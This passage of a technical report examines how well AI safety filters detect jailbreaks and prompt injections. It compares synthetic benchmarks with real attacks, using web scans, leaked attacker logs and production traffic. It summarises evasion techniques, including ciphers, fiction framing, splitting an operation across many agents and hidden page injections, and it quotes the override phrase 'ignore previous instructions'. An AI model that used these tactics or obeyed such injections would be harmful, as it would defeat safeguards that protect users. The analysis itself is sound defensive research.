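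Newer test sets also rely on published methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, applies documented attacks, some of them several years old, to a set of seed prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack, only one of which consists of jailbreaks collected in the wild.

### The mix of types

Disguises such as ciphers are more common in some records of people attacking AI systems than in others. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who were attacking deployed safeguards. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the attack dialogues used impersonation or fiction. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of any attack family, at 9.4%.

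One plausible explanation is that people use only as much disguise as they need. The testers were trying to break strong safeguards, while the users in the Talos logs often got what they wanted with a simple excuse. If this explanation is right, the mix of attacks depends partly on the filter, and a stricter filter would receive more ciphers. Filters did worst on BELLS-O's ASCII-art items. These items would count for very little in a mix like that of the Talos logs, but they might matter more for a service that blocks simple excuses.

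For indirect prompt injection, the public web gives researchers something they can count. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two databases of internet-facing systems. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand or in groups of similar cases. About half were genuine, which left 15,387 injections on 2,042 sites. The researchers inferred the purpose of each from its wording:

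| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several purposes. Data theft, one of the two goals that the agent benchmarks test, accounts for 13 cases. It may still deserve a large share of a test because one successful theft can do serious damage.

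Google scanned the same public archive and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search results, or efforts to keep AI agents away. The few that aimed at data theft were unsophisticated. But Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks.

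Even with a full count of real attacks, each template's share depends on whether we count injections or sites. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,463 injections on just two sites that used a template telling the AI to write a story. Another template, which tells the AI to repeat a fixed string forever, accounted for 1,023 injections on 1,018 sites. Neither count shows how often an agent would encounter each template, because that depends on which pages the agent visits. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, where many agents probably spend much of their time.

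### Wording and length

Real injections are far more repetitive than a carefully made test set. The 15,387 cases reduce to 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95% of the cases and 144 occur only once. Synthetic pipelines usually remove this repetition. For instance, the model that wrote the BELLS-O prompts was instructed not to reuse an idea.

Suppose a filter catches every injection that uses one of the 54 common templates and half of those that use the other 309. It would catch about 97.5% of the injections on the web, but only about 57% of those in a test set with one example of each template. Both figures are correct, but the second mostly measures how well the filter catches rare attacks.

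Large synthetic collections can also be repetitive. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times. In one of the datasets that *Beyond AUROC* uses, all the attacks made the same underlying request, and mainly the machine-made suffixes differed. The researchers had to build a new version with 850 different requests to test whether detectors could handle variety. Unlike templates that recur often on the web, repetition in a synthetic collection reflects how someone made the data rather than how attackers behave.

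Real injections appear plain partly because of how they were found. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their cases directly order the AI to drop its task, but they had searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They acknowledge that the search could miss disguised, implicit and non-English injections, and they cite a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes disguised ones. The Talos logs, which contain no elaborate encoding, are stronger evidence that real attacks are plain, because the researchers could read whole conversations, although only those of certain attackers.

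An injection on a web page is often one sentence in a very long document. About 70% of the cases were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 0.2% with the raw server response. However, 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the input was too long for some models. A filter might also have trouble with long inputs, and a test made of isolated injection sentences would not reveal this.

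The users in the Cisco Talos logs often wrote short, careless messages, such as "u do it", and relied on the assistant to remember what they were working on. Some wrote in Turkish, Brazilian Portuguese or Chinese, which was usually their own language, with the slang and spelling mistakes that translated prompts tend to lack. In synthetic test sets, a non-English prompt is typically an English request that was translated to disguise it.

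### One message or a long session

A typical test item is a single message, and the dialogues in OpenAI's jailbreak test have five turns, but real attacks can be much longer. In the Talos logs, one operator had two sessions in which the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, and another worked through 64 sessions. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein found that 80% of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity had used Claude Code, which lets the model run commands and edit files. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, often with several agents.

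Long sessions create a labelling problem that better-worded test prompts can't solve. Talos describes an automated hacking toolkit that divided an operation among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Each request looked like routine technical work on its own. A tester who copied these requests into a test set one by one would have to label most of them harmless, and a filter that passed them all would get a high score even though the operation succeeded. The violation exists only in the session as a whole, so both the test item and the filter's input must cover at least the whole session.

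Sometimes even a whole session doesn't contain the full attack. OpenAI describes a malware developer who used a small number of accounts and reworked the same code across conversations, mixing requests that needed deep expertise with routine tasks. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. No single provider's filter receives all of an attack of this kind.

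### Intent hidden in ordinary requests

A person who writes a synthetic attack knows its purpose and usually makes it visible. BELLS-O, for example, included only prompts with clearly visible harmful intent. In the Talos logs, people with very different purposes made much the same requests. One user appeared to be a legitimate researcher, with a real bug-bounty engagement and a written list of the systems they were allowed to test. Others used the words "bug bounty" without any supporting evidence. In several cases, the Talos researchers could not tell which kind of user had made the requests.

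A filter that uses only the text can't distinguish an honest claim from a false one with the same wording. If 100 users send the same request and 40 of them are lying about their permission, the filter must either pass all 40 attacks or block 60 legitimate users. Synthetic test sets seldom contain identical texts with different labels, so results on them don't reflect this limit on accuracy. A service needs evidence from outside the message, such as proof of authorisation, to do better. In the logs, models sometimes responded with a request for such proof and sometimes treated an unsupported claim as sufficient.

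The conversation can also lack the fact that determines whether a request is abusive. One user was building a system to send bulk email, and whether this was abuse depended largely on whether the recipients had ever signed up. The model objected at first but stopped when the user claimed the recipients had. Talos found evidence against the claim in the names of the user's datasets and in old public complaints about the company.

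Web injections may be defensive. Between 27% and 47% of the cases that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to protect data or expose bots. The "disrupt" category is ambiguous too, because site operators had planted 78% of all the injections, and an instruction to return random numbers may be meant to spoil an unwelcome scraper's data. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and their operating instructions, and has said it will stop. An agent's user would probably want a filter to block those prompts whatever the company's reason, but it is less clear whether a filter should block a request to credit a page's author.

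### Biases in the records of real attacks

Each record also over-represents certain attackers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos found its logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online. People who secure their servers badly may also write less careful prompts, so the logs probably understate how sophisticated attackers are. But some careful attackers may run models without safety training on their own machines, where they don't need to disguise their prompts and no filter checks them. Leaving those attackers out would not distort the mix of attacks that filters face.

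AI companies' reports cover only the users they caught. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because these had enough detail to classify what the users had done. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Such reports leave out attackers whom both the automated safeguards and the investigators missed, so a filter tested on these reports' data would tend to look better than it is. The same problem affects moderation data that the filter helped to select.

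How a record classifies attacks can also mislead. In the same study, 64.7% of the accounts used AI to obfuscate files or information, which refers to hiding malware from security software, not disguising prompts. Guru and colleagues used a catalogue of what attackers do to their victims, so their large sample of real misuse gives little information about how users got past the model's safeguards.

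Published case studies are even more selective. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on incident response, which covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security non-profit OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the most serious risk to language-model applications, despite the low number of incidents, which could mean that few attacks succeed or that few victims notice.

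Web scans are also incomplete. The archive that both scans used leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents while giving ordinary crawlers a clean page. The scans probably miss some of the more deliberate attacks, since someone who hides an injection from crawlers is unlikely to be playing a prank.

Contests avoid some of these problems because the organisers can record every attempt, including failures. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest, people tried to hijack an AI email assistant by sending it messages. They wrote the messages themselves, but the organisers chose the target, the goal and the rules for winning. Entrants risk nothing by failing, and they may try a strange idea because it is interesting. Participants in the challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* had limited time and resources, so they wrote prompts by hand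 rather than using automated optimisation. The 51% share for impersonation and fiction therefore describes what people try under those conditions, and criminals with more time and resources might try something else.

Testers can copy the form of real attacks without knowing how often each kind occurs. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, adapts attacks that the company has observed and inserts them into long office tasks, which should make the attacks and their context more realistic. But the company's pipeline still determines how many attacks of each kind are included, and PromptArmor has a reason to favour attacks that work because it promotes the benchmark by citing their high success rate against leading models.

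## Do scores on synthetic attacks predict scores on real ones?

Differences between real and synthetic attacks matter to a tester only if they change a filter's score. Researchers have looked for such changes by testing filters on datasets not used to train them, on attacks by a new author, and on items from live traffic. Only live traffic contains real attacks, so the other two tests show only how much a score depends on the test set.

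### New datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. The malicious items include jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets, and the harmless ones include emails and ordinary chatbot instructions. Fomin trained simple classifiers to predict whether an item is malicious from a language model's internal signals while the model processes it.

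The usual way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the items, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. The leave-one-dataset-out test prevents this:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train a classifier on all the others.
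3. Use it to score every item in the dataset left out.
4. Repeat for each dataset in turn, with a new classifier each time.
5. Pool the scores and calculate how well they separate attacks from harmless items.

Fomin merged two datasets that share a task, so the procedure had 17 rounds. He measured the separation with AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

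With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The chance of ranking a harmless item above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Part of the drop may come from pooling scores from the 17 classifiers, which don't necessarily score on the same scale. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely among them.

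Results for single datasets avoid this problem and also show large losses. For each of six datasets, Fomin compared accuracy on the official test items with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, although the two accuracies for each dataset were measured on different samples. On the Enron collection of company emails, which are all harmless, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

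The items most like real attacks are probably those from LLMail-Inject, the contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. A classifier trained on the other datasets detected 71.4% of them. The same method detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a synthetic collection, and correctly classified 63.1% of the items in BIPIA, another synthetic collection that consists almost entirely of attacks. The contest attacks were thus harder to detect than those in one synthetic collection and easier than those in the other. But the result is fragile, because detection of the contest attacks fell to 29.1% when Fomin read the model's signals four tokens later.

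A small fall in AUC can accompany a much larger fall in detection, because AUC covers every threshold and a deployed filter uses only one. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on one group of datasets and tested them on another. The simplest classifier considers only which words occur in a prompt. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.95, but its detection rate fell from 62% to 40%. A stronger classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, lost only 0.02 in AUC and five percentage points in detection rate.

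### Dataset shortcuts

Fomin's explanation is that classifiers partly learn to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless items, so any feature that identifies one of these eleven also reveals the label. A classifier can learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless without learning anything about attacks. It can similarly rely on patterns that a generator leaves in synthetic text.

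The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset each item came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Datasets with a single label can't be the whole problem, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that mix attacks and harmless items.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts by measuring how much of each feature's weight in a classifier remained after one dataset was removed from training. A feature that helps detect attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is removed. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 counted as shortcuts because they lost at least half their weight, or began to count in the opposite direction, when some dataset was removed. The one-half cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

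Six of the 14 features would have passed a simpler check because they were clearly more common in attacks than in harmless text. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. The simpler check is therefore not enough to find shortcuts, since a feature can be common in attacks only because of which datasets the tester combined.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, which changed leave-one-dataset-out results by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or label counted in training, and none of these helped. A fifth used adversarial training against a component that predicted which dataset each example came from. It gained 0.4 points but was unstable. A sixth, tried on a different model, deleted the shortcut features and gained 0.7 points.

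The remaining remedy was to remove the 16 directions in the model's signals that best identified the datasets. Detection improved by 21.4 points on the LLMail-Inject attacks but fell by 34.4 points on the InjecAgent attacks. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to help identify attacks too, so a developer can't simply delete them.

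Fomin doesn't claim to have proved that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 features from the Llama classifier lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. The size of the gap depends on the choice of datasets. If several were produced by similar methods, leaving one out is an easy test, and the classifier could perform worse in deployment than the test suggests. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the test could either overestimate or underestimate performance in deployment.

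### Filters that have already seen the benchmark

Fomin knew what his classifiers had trained on, but someone who downloads a finished filter usually doesn't. If its developers trained it on a public benchmark (benchmark contamination), a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well the filter detects other attacks.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the agents' tool calls without a language model, first in a clean environment and then with injections in the data. Tool outputs that changed between the two runs contained injections, and the rest were harmless. Liu set each detector's threshold separately for each benchmark to give a 1% false-positive rate.

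The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. In an earlier comparison of nine filters, the conclusion that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively was based on BIPIA.

PIGuard was no better at catching attacks it had seen in training. Its training data also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu inserted all 62 into the tool outputs of τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen and 55.8% of the others. He concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data, whether or not it has seen the same attack text.

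The results of Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, fit this explanation. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but 37.7% in BIPIA. Its developers trained it on inputs typical of agents, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, though his search could find only exact copies. Only these two detectors had enough published training data to search, so contamination remains possible for the other thirteen.

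### A new author

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts place a request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a company's security review. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

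These figures are accuracies, not detection rates, so they also count harmless prompts that a filter correctly allows. Judging by the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that rarely blocks anything has an advantage on the public set. By a rough calculation from the same totals, Qwen3Guard-8B detected about 90% of the public attacks and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. The harmless prompts therefore explain little of its drop in accuracy.

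For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the same calculation gives about 50% on the public attacks and between 46% and 53% on the new ones, so it may not have become any worse at detecting attacks. Young recommends it as possibly a better choice against new attacks, but it detected attacks poorly to begin with. It let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts, so more than a third apparently produced no verdict that the study's software could read. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

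Some of the new prompts may not be violations. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing a vendor database. In another, the user asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. That is an ordinary question, and a filter that passed it was probably right. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but they could agree that a prompt is a violation even if it doesn't break the policies these filters enforce.

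The 57-point fall may have occurred because Qwen3Guard-8B was trained on the public prompts, because the new prompts are harder, or because some of their labels are wrong. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, that the choice of attacks may have favoured styles expected to succeed, and that a result on 145 prompts has a margin of error of about eight points.

The new prompts were written for the test, so they are also no closer to real attacks than the public ones. The public set includes several hundred jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. On average, the filters let through 46% of these, compared with 8–24% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a research benchmark, depending on the category. This suggests that plain benchmark requests are easier to catch than what users try, but the JailbreakBench requests are not disguised, so the difference reflects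 the type of attack as well as who wrote it.

### Attacks from live traffic

The best comparison of real and synthetic attacks comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor, whose production filter appears in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Sangfor built six test sets, mainly from live traffic, and three of them cover new jailbreak techniques. For each of these techniques, its researchers also reproduced a set of attacks from published work, so testers can compare real and reproduced attacks that use the same general technique.

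Sangfor reports every result as F1. With R for the detection rate and P for precision (the share of flagged items that really are attacks), the formula is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on the proportion of harmless items in a test, because precision does. For example, Zizzo and colleagues trained a DeBERTa classifier whose F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.67 on unseen datasets, where attacks made up 3.5% of the items, compared with 16% in the original data. If attacks had made up 16% of the unseen datasets too, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.88.

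Sangfor's reproduced sets contain no harmless items at all. Every flagged item is an attack, so P is 1, and the formula simplifies to F1 = 2R / (1 + R). Rearranging gives the detection rate:

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

On a set that contains only attacks, an F1 of 0.61 means a detection rate of 44%. The production sets also contain harmless items, and false alarms on those items lower F1, so the same formula gives the lowest detection rate a filter could have at the reported F1.

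The clearest results are for attacks rewritten in classical Chinese. The production set has 1,039 attacks and 898 harmless items, and the reproduced set has 500 attacks. The table converts the published scores of five filters:

| Filter | Production F1 | Production detection rate | Reproduced F1 | Reproduced detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 93.4% | at least 87.6% | 61.1% | 44.0% |
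| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 89.0% | at least 80.1% | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Sangfor's original filter | 72.7% | at least 57.1% | 74.8% | 59.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 59.5% | at least 42.3% | 70.6% | 54.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 40.0% | at least 25.0% | 16.2% | 8.8% |

Of the eight open filters Sangfor tested, seven must have detected a larger share of the production attacks than of the reproduced ones. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the gap is at least 43 percentage points. A tester who had only the reproduced attacks would have underestimated how well that filter detects this technique in Sangfor's traffic.

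One likely reason is that the published method searches for wordings that get past a model's safeguards, while a user may stop at the first attempt that works. The rewriting may also have made some requests too obscure to count as violations, in which case the filter was not wrong to miss them.

For role-play attacks, the F1 scores of Sangfor's original filter are close, at 84.1% on production items and 82.2% on reproduced ones. The detection rates differ more. The published rate on production attacks is 97.4%, while the rate on reproduced attacks works out at 69.8%. The filter also flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play items in production, which lowered its F1 there. It seems to have blocked most of what looked like role-play in production, but to have recognised the published attack less often. The reproduced role-play attacks are all in English, while the production items are in both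 Chinese and English, so language may explain part of the difference.

For the third technique, which hides a request in mathematical notation, the harmless items leave too much uncertainty to tell whether the production detection rates are higher or lower than the reproduced ones.

According to the paper's appendix, the production sets contain harmful items that the filter let through and harmless items that it wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases that Sangfor's security team added. The sets are therefore not random samples of real attacks. A filter tested only on its own mistakes would have a detection rate of zero, however well it performed on other traffic.

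The selection can't have been this strict. The version in production when the role-play attacks appeared has a published F1 of 87.3% on the resulting test set, and a filter that misses every attack has an F1 of zero. Some items must have entered the set another way, perhaps because they resembled the filter's mistakes, but the paper doesn't give their share.

Selecting the filter's mistakes makes the production attacks harder for Sangfor's own filter, and probably for others with similar weaknesses. Without this selection, the gap in favour of production attacks would probably be larger. The selection also means that neither the detection rates nor the false-positive rates describe all of Sangfor's traffic. The filter probably blocks a far smaller share of ordinary messages than 66.9%.

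### Harmless items from live traffic

In *Backprompting* (2025), Cheng, Gentile and colleagues at IBM tested a different kind of check on live traffic, one that detects health advice in a chatbot's answers. They had plenty of human-written examples but few labelled chatbot answers. To make the examples resemble production text, they asked a language model what question each one might answer, then had the model answer that question. People labelled one example in each cluster of similar answers, and the researchers applied that label to the rest of the cluster.

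The researchers trained the same small model in four ways. One version used only the original academic datasets and another only the synthetic answers. A third, the one-stage version, used the academic datasets plus synthetic answers on general topics. The two-stage version then received further training on synthetic answers that were mostly about health. The researchers tested all four on a benchmark of 402 items and on 5,000 items from production:

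| Training | Benchmark detection rate | Benchmark false-positive rate | Production false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 81.3% | 18.6% | 3.88% |
| Synthetic | 76.3% | 9.3% | 2.46% |
| One-stage | 72.2% | 19.3% | 0.70% |
| Two-stage | 85.1% | 14.3% | 2.86% |

(The benchmark false-positive rates follow from the published precision and detection rates.)

Training on synthetic answers transferred better to production than training on academic data, with about 123 false alarms in 5,000 items compared with 194. The benchmark accuracies of these two versions, 82.1% and 81.3%, differed by only three items. The one-stage version had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the four but by far the fewest false alarms in production. General topics made up 93% of the production items, and this version's training data included nearly 10,000 examples on general topics.

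For each version, the reported accuracy and false-positive rate add up to almost exactly 100%, as happens when a test contains hardly any violations. The appendix confirms that only 8 of the 5,000 production items were health advice. Another 350 were about health but gave no advice, and the rest were about something else.

With only eight violations, the production test measures little besides false alarms. The rounded figures imply that the one-stage version missed about three of them and the two-stage version missed none. Eight violations are too few to compare detection rates, but the apparent misses are a good reason not to call the one-stage version the best filter. The test items also came from a single continuous period, so they may not represent other times.

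False alarms on harmless text can also be hard to predict from a synthetic test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained prompt-injection detectors and tested them on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test items wrongly flagged about a third of the security-related prompts taken from public collections. The test deliberately concentrates on difficult prompts, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic. Adding difficult harmless examples to the detector's training almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts the researchers had curated, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Testing only on the curated prompts would therefore have overstated the improvement.

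### Whether rankings survive

Someone choosing between filters may not need exact scores if the best filter on a test is also the best in deployment. One way to measure this is to count how often two tests rank each pair of filters in the same order. Unrelated rankings match on about half the pairs. Several of the studies report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

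An experiment from industrial security allows a comparison between a simulation and the real thing. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) evaluates 11 attack detectors on a simulated industrial process and on a real plant. The table compares it with the studies of safety filters, treating ties as negligible where a study reports only τ:

| Comparison | Measure | Filters | Pairs in the same order |
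|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA and AgentDojo (Liu) | Detection rate | 15 | about 50% |
| Public and new prompts (Young) | Accuracy | 9 | 53% |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench (Liu) | Detection rate | 15 | about 64% |
| Production and reproduced classical Chinese (Sangfor) | F1 | 8 | 71% |
| Production and reproduced role-play (Sangfor) | F1 | 8 | 71% |
| Simulated and real plant | AUC | 11 | about 78% |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench (Liu) | False-positive rate | 15 | about 84% |
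| Production and reproduced notation (Sangfor) | F1 | 8 | 86% |

Filter rankings seem to stay moderately consistent when both tests use the same technique or a similar setting, and hardly at all when the setting or the author's style changes. Most of these percentages are uncertain because so few filters were tested. Rankings based on accuracy or F1 can also change when the tests contain different shares of harmless items, which affects the comparisons from Young and Sangfor.

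Two tests can agree on how most pairs of filters rank but disagree on which filter is best. In Sangfor's tests, much of the agreement comes from the two ShieldGemma filters, which were near the bottom everywhere. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest F1 of the eight open filters on production attacks in classical Chinese, but YuFeng-XGuard-8B was well ahead of it on reproduced ones. A test on reproduced attacks like this one can help a buyer rule out weak filters but is less useful for choosing among strong ones.

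Scores close to 100% are especially unreliable for ranking models. In Fomin's cross-validation, all four models had an AUC between 0.996 and 0.999, and the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B came last. When he tested the models on datasets left out of training, it came second with 0.912, far ahead of the two Qwen models at 0.845 and 0.829.

The ranking of detectors can also change with the threshold. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), several detectors with good AUC or F1 scores were much less useful at a low false-positive rate. On one dataset with difficult harmless prompts, a simple word-based classifier had a higher macro F1 than the neural models. A buyer therefore needs a ranking at the false-positive rate their service can tolerate.

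False-positive rates may be more stable than detection rates. Liu found that detectors that often flagged harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, although the two benchmarks use different tools and data formats. However, false alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Similarly, the one-stage version of IBM's health-advice check had the highest false-positive rate on the benchmark but the lowest in production. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on the kind of text that the filter will screen, which is much easier to collect than real attacks.

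### The size and direction of the gap

No single correction turns a synthetic score into a real one, because synthetic scores can be too high or too low. Familiarity with a benchmark inflates a filter's score. On less familiar material, Fomin's classifiers lost 8 to 16.5 points of AUC, and Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate fell by more than 50 points on Young's prompts. Attacks that a search method has tuned to defeat safeguards can make a filter look worse than it is, as they probably did for Qwen3Guard-8B in classical Chinese.

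The 86% from the hypothetical test could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the detection rate on real attacks. The real rate is probably lower if the filter's developers trained it on attacks from the same generator or the same public collections. It may well be higher if the testers kept only attacks that had already fooled other filters. A tester can often find out which applies by asking how the developers trained the filter and how the testers chose the attacks, but the answers won't show how large the error is.

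To measure how much scores on synthetic attacks differ from scores on real ones, a tester would need a random sample of live traffic, labelled without regard to the filter's verdicts and large enough to contain many attacks. None of these studies has such a sample. Violations made up 0.16% of IBM's production items, and at that rate a tester would have to label about 125,000 items to find 200 violations.

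## What does splitting results by check type fix?

The 86% from the hypothetical test is an average of four quite different detection rates. In stratified reporting, testers divide the attacks into subgroups, or strata, and score each one separately. The simplest way to divide them is by the check that each attack targets:

| Check | Attacks | Blocked | Detection rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
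| Harmful content | 250 | 240 | 96% | ±2.4 points |
| Jailbreak | 250 | 225 | 90% | ±3.7 points |
| Prompt injection | 250 | 175 | 70% | ±5.7 points |
| Private data | 250 | 220 | 88% | ±4.0 points |

The filter's developers can see that prompt injection accounts for 75 of the 140 misses. Others can use the table to recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of attacks, which they couldn't do with the 86% alone.

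### The reweighted detection rate

The 86% gives each check a weight of 25% because the testers wrote the same number of attacks for each. A reweighted detection rate uses each stratum's share of real attacks instead:

reweighted detection rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p is the detection rate in a stratum, w is that stratum's share of real attacks, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose 20% of real attacks seek harmful content, 10% are jailbreaks, 60% are prompt injections and 10% go after private data. The rate is then:

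(0.2 × 96%) + (0.1 × 90%) + (0.6 × 70%) + (0.1 × 88%) = 79.0%

Nobody had to run the filter again. The result is seven points lower because most real attacks in this example are of the type the filter handles worst.

Each check type's share of real attacks has to come from evidence outside the test, and any error in these shares carries over to the overall rate. For example, moving ten percentage points of real attacks from harmful content to prompt injection lowers the overall rate by 2.6 points. Testers who don't know the shares can still say that the overall rate is between 70% and 96%, provided the four per-check rates hold for real attacks.

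Reweighting also changes the precision of the estimate. If n is the number of attacks in a stratum and the strata are independent samples, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(sum over strata of w² × p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a margin of ±2.1 points with equal weights and ±3.5 points with the real shares. Under the real shares, prompt injection has 60% of the weight but only 250 of the attacks, so it contributes 96% of the variance. The formula treats the shares as exactly known, so the true uncertainty is larger.

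### Differences between strata

Real filters can vary far more between types of attack than the hypothetical one does. Fomin ran two of Meta's filters on his collection of public datasets:

| Attack category | Prompt Guard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% |
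| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Meta built LlamaGuard to moderate content and Prompt Guard to catch manipulated prompts, so some of the low rates are for attacks the filter wasn't built to catch. An overall average would hide this, and which filter scored higher would depend on the mix of datasets. If all attacks were either harmful requests or indirect injections, LlamaGuard would catch more of them once harmful requests made up more than about 14% of attacks. An operator could also run both filters, which would catch at least the higher percentage in each row, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%.

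Neither filter has a result for attacks that reach agents through tool calls, because neither can process an agent's tool definitions. An average over the remaining categories does not show this gap. Anyone who runs an agent should count those attacks as misses.

Which categories a filter handles best also depends on its threshold. At a false-positive rate of 6.8%, Fomin's own classifier caught 69.7% of harmful requests and 79.2% of attempts to extract secrets. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4%, but the classifier then caught only 45.8% of harmful requests and 11.5% of extraction attempts. A table of per-check rates therefore describes a filter at only one threshold.

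Kang and colleagues split their results by field of use. They ran 19 filters on GuardSet-X, and the detection rates of four of them include some striking contrasts:

| Field | LlamaGuard 2 | LlamaGuard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 36.3% | 54.8% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
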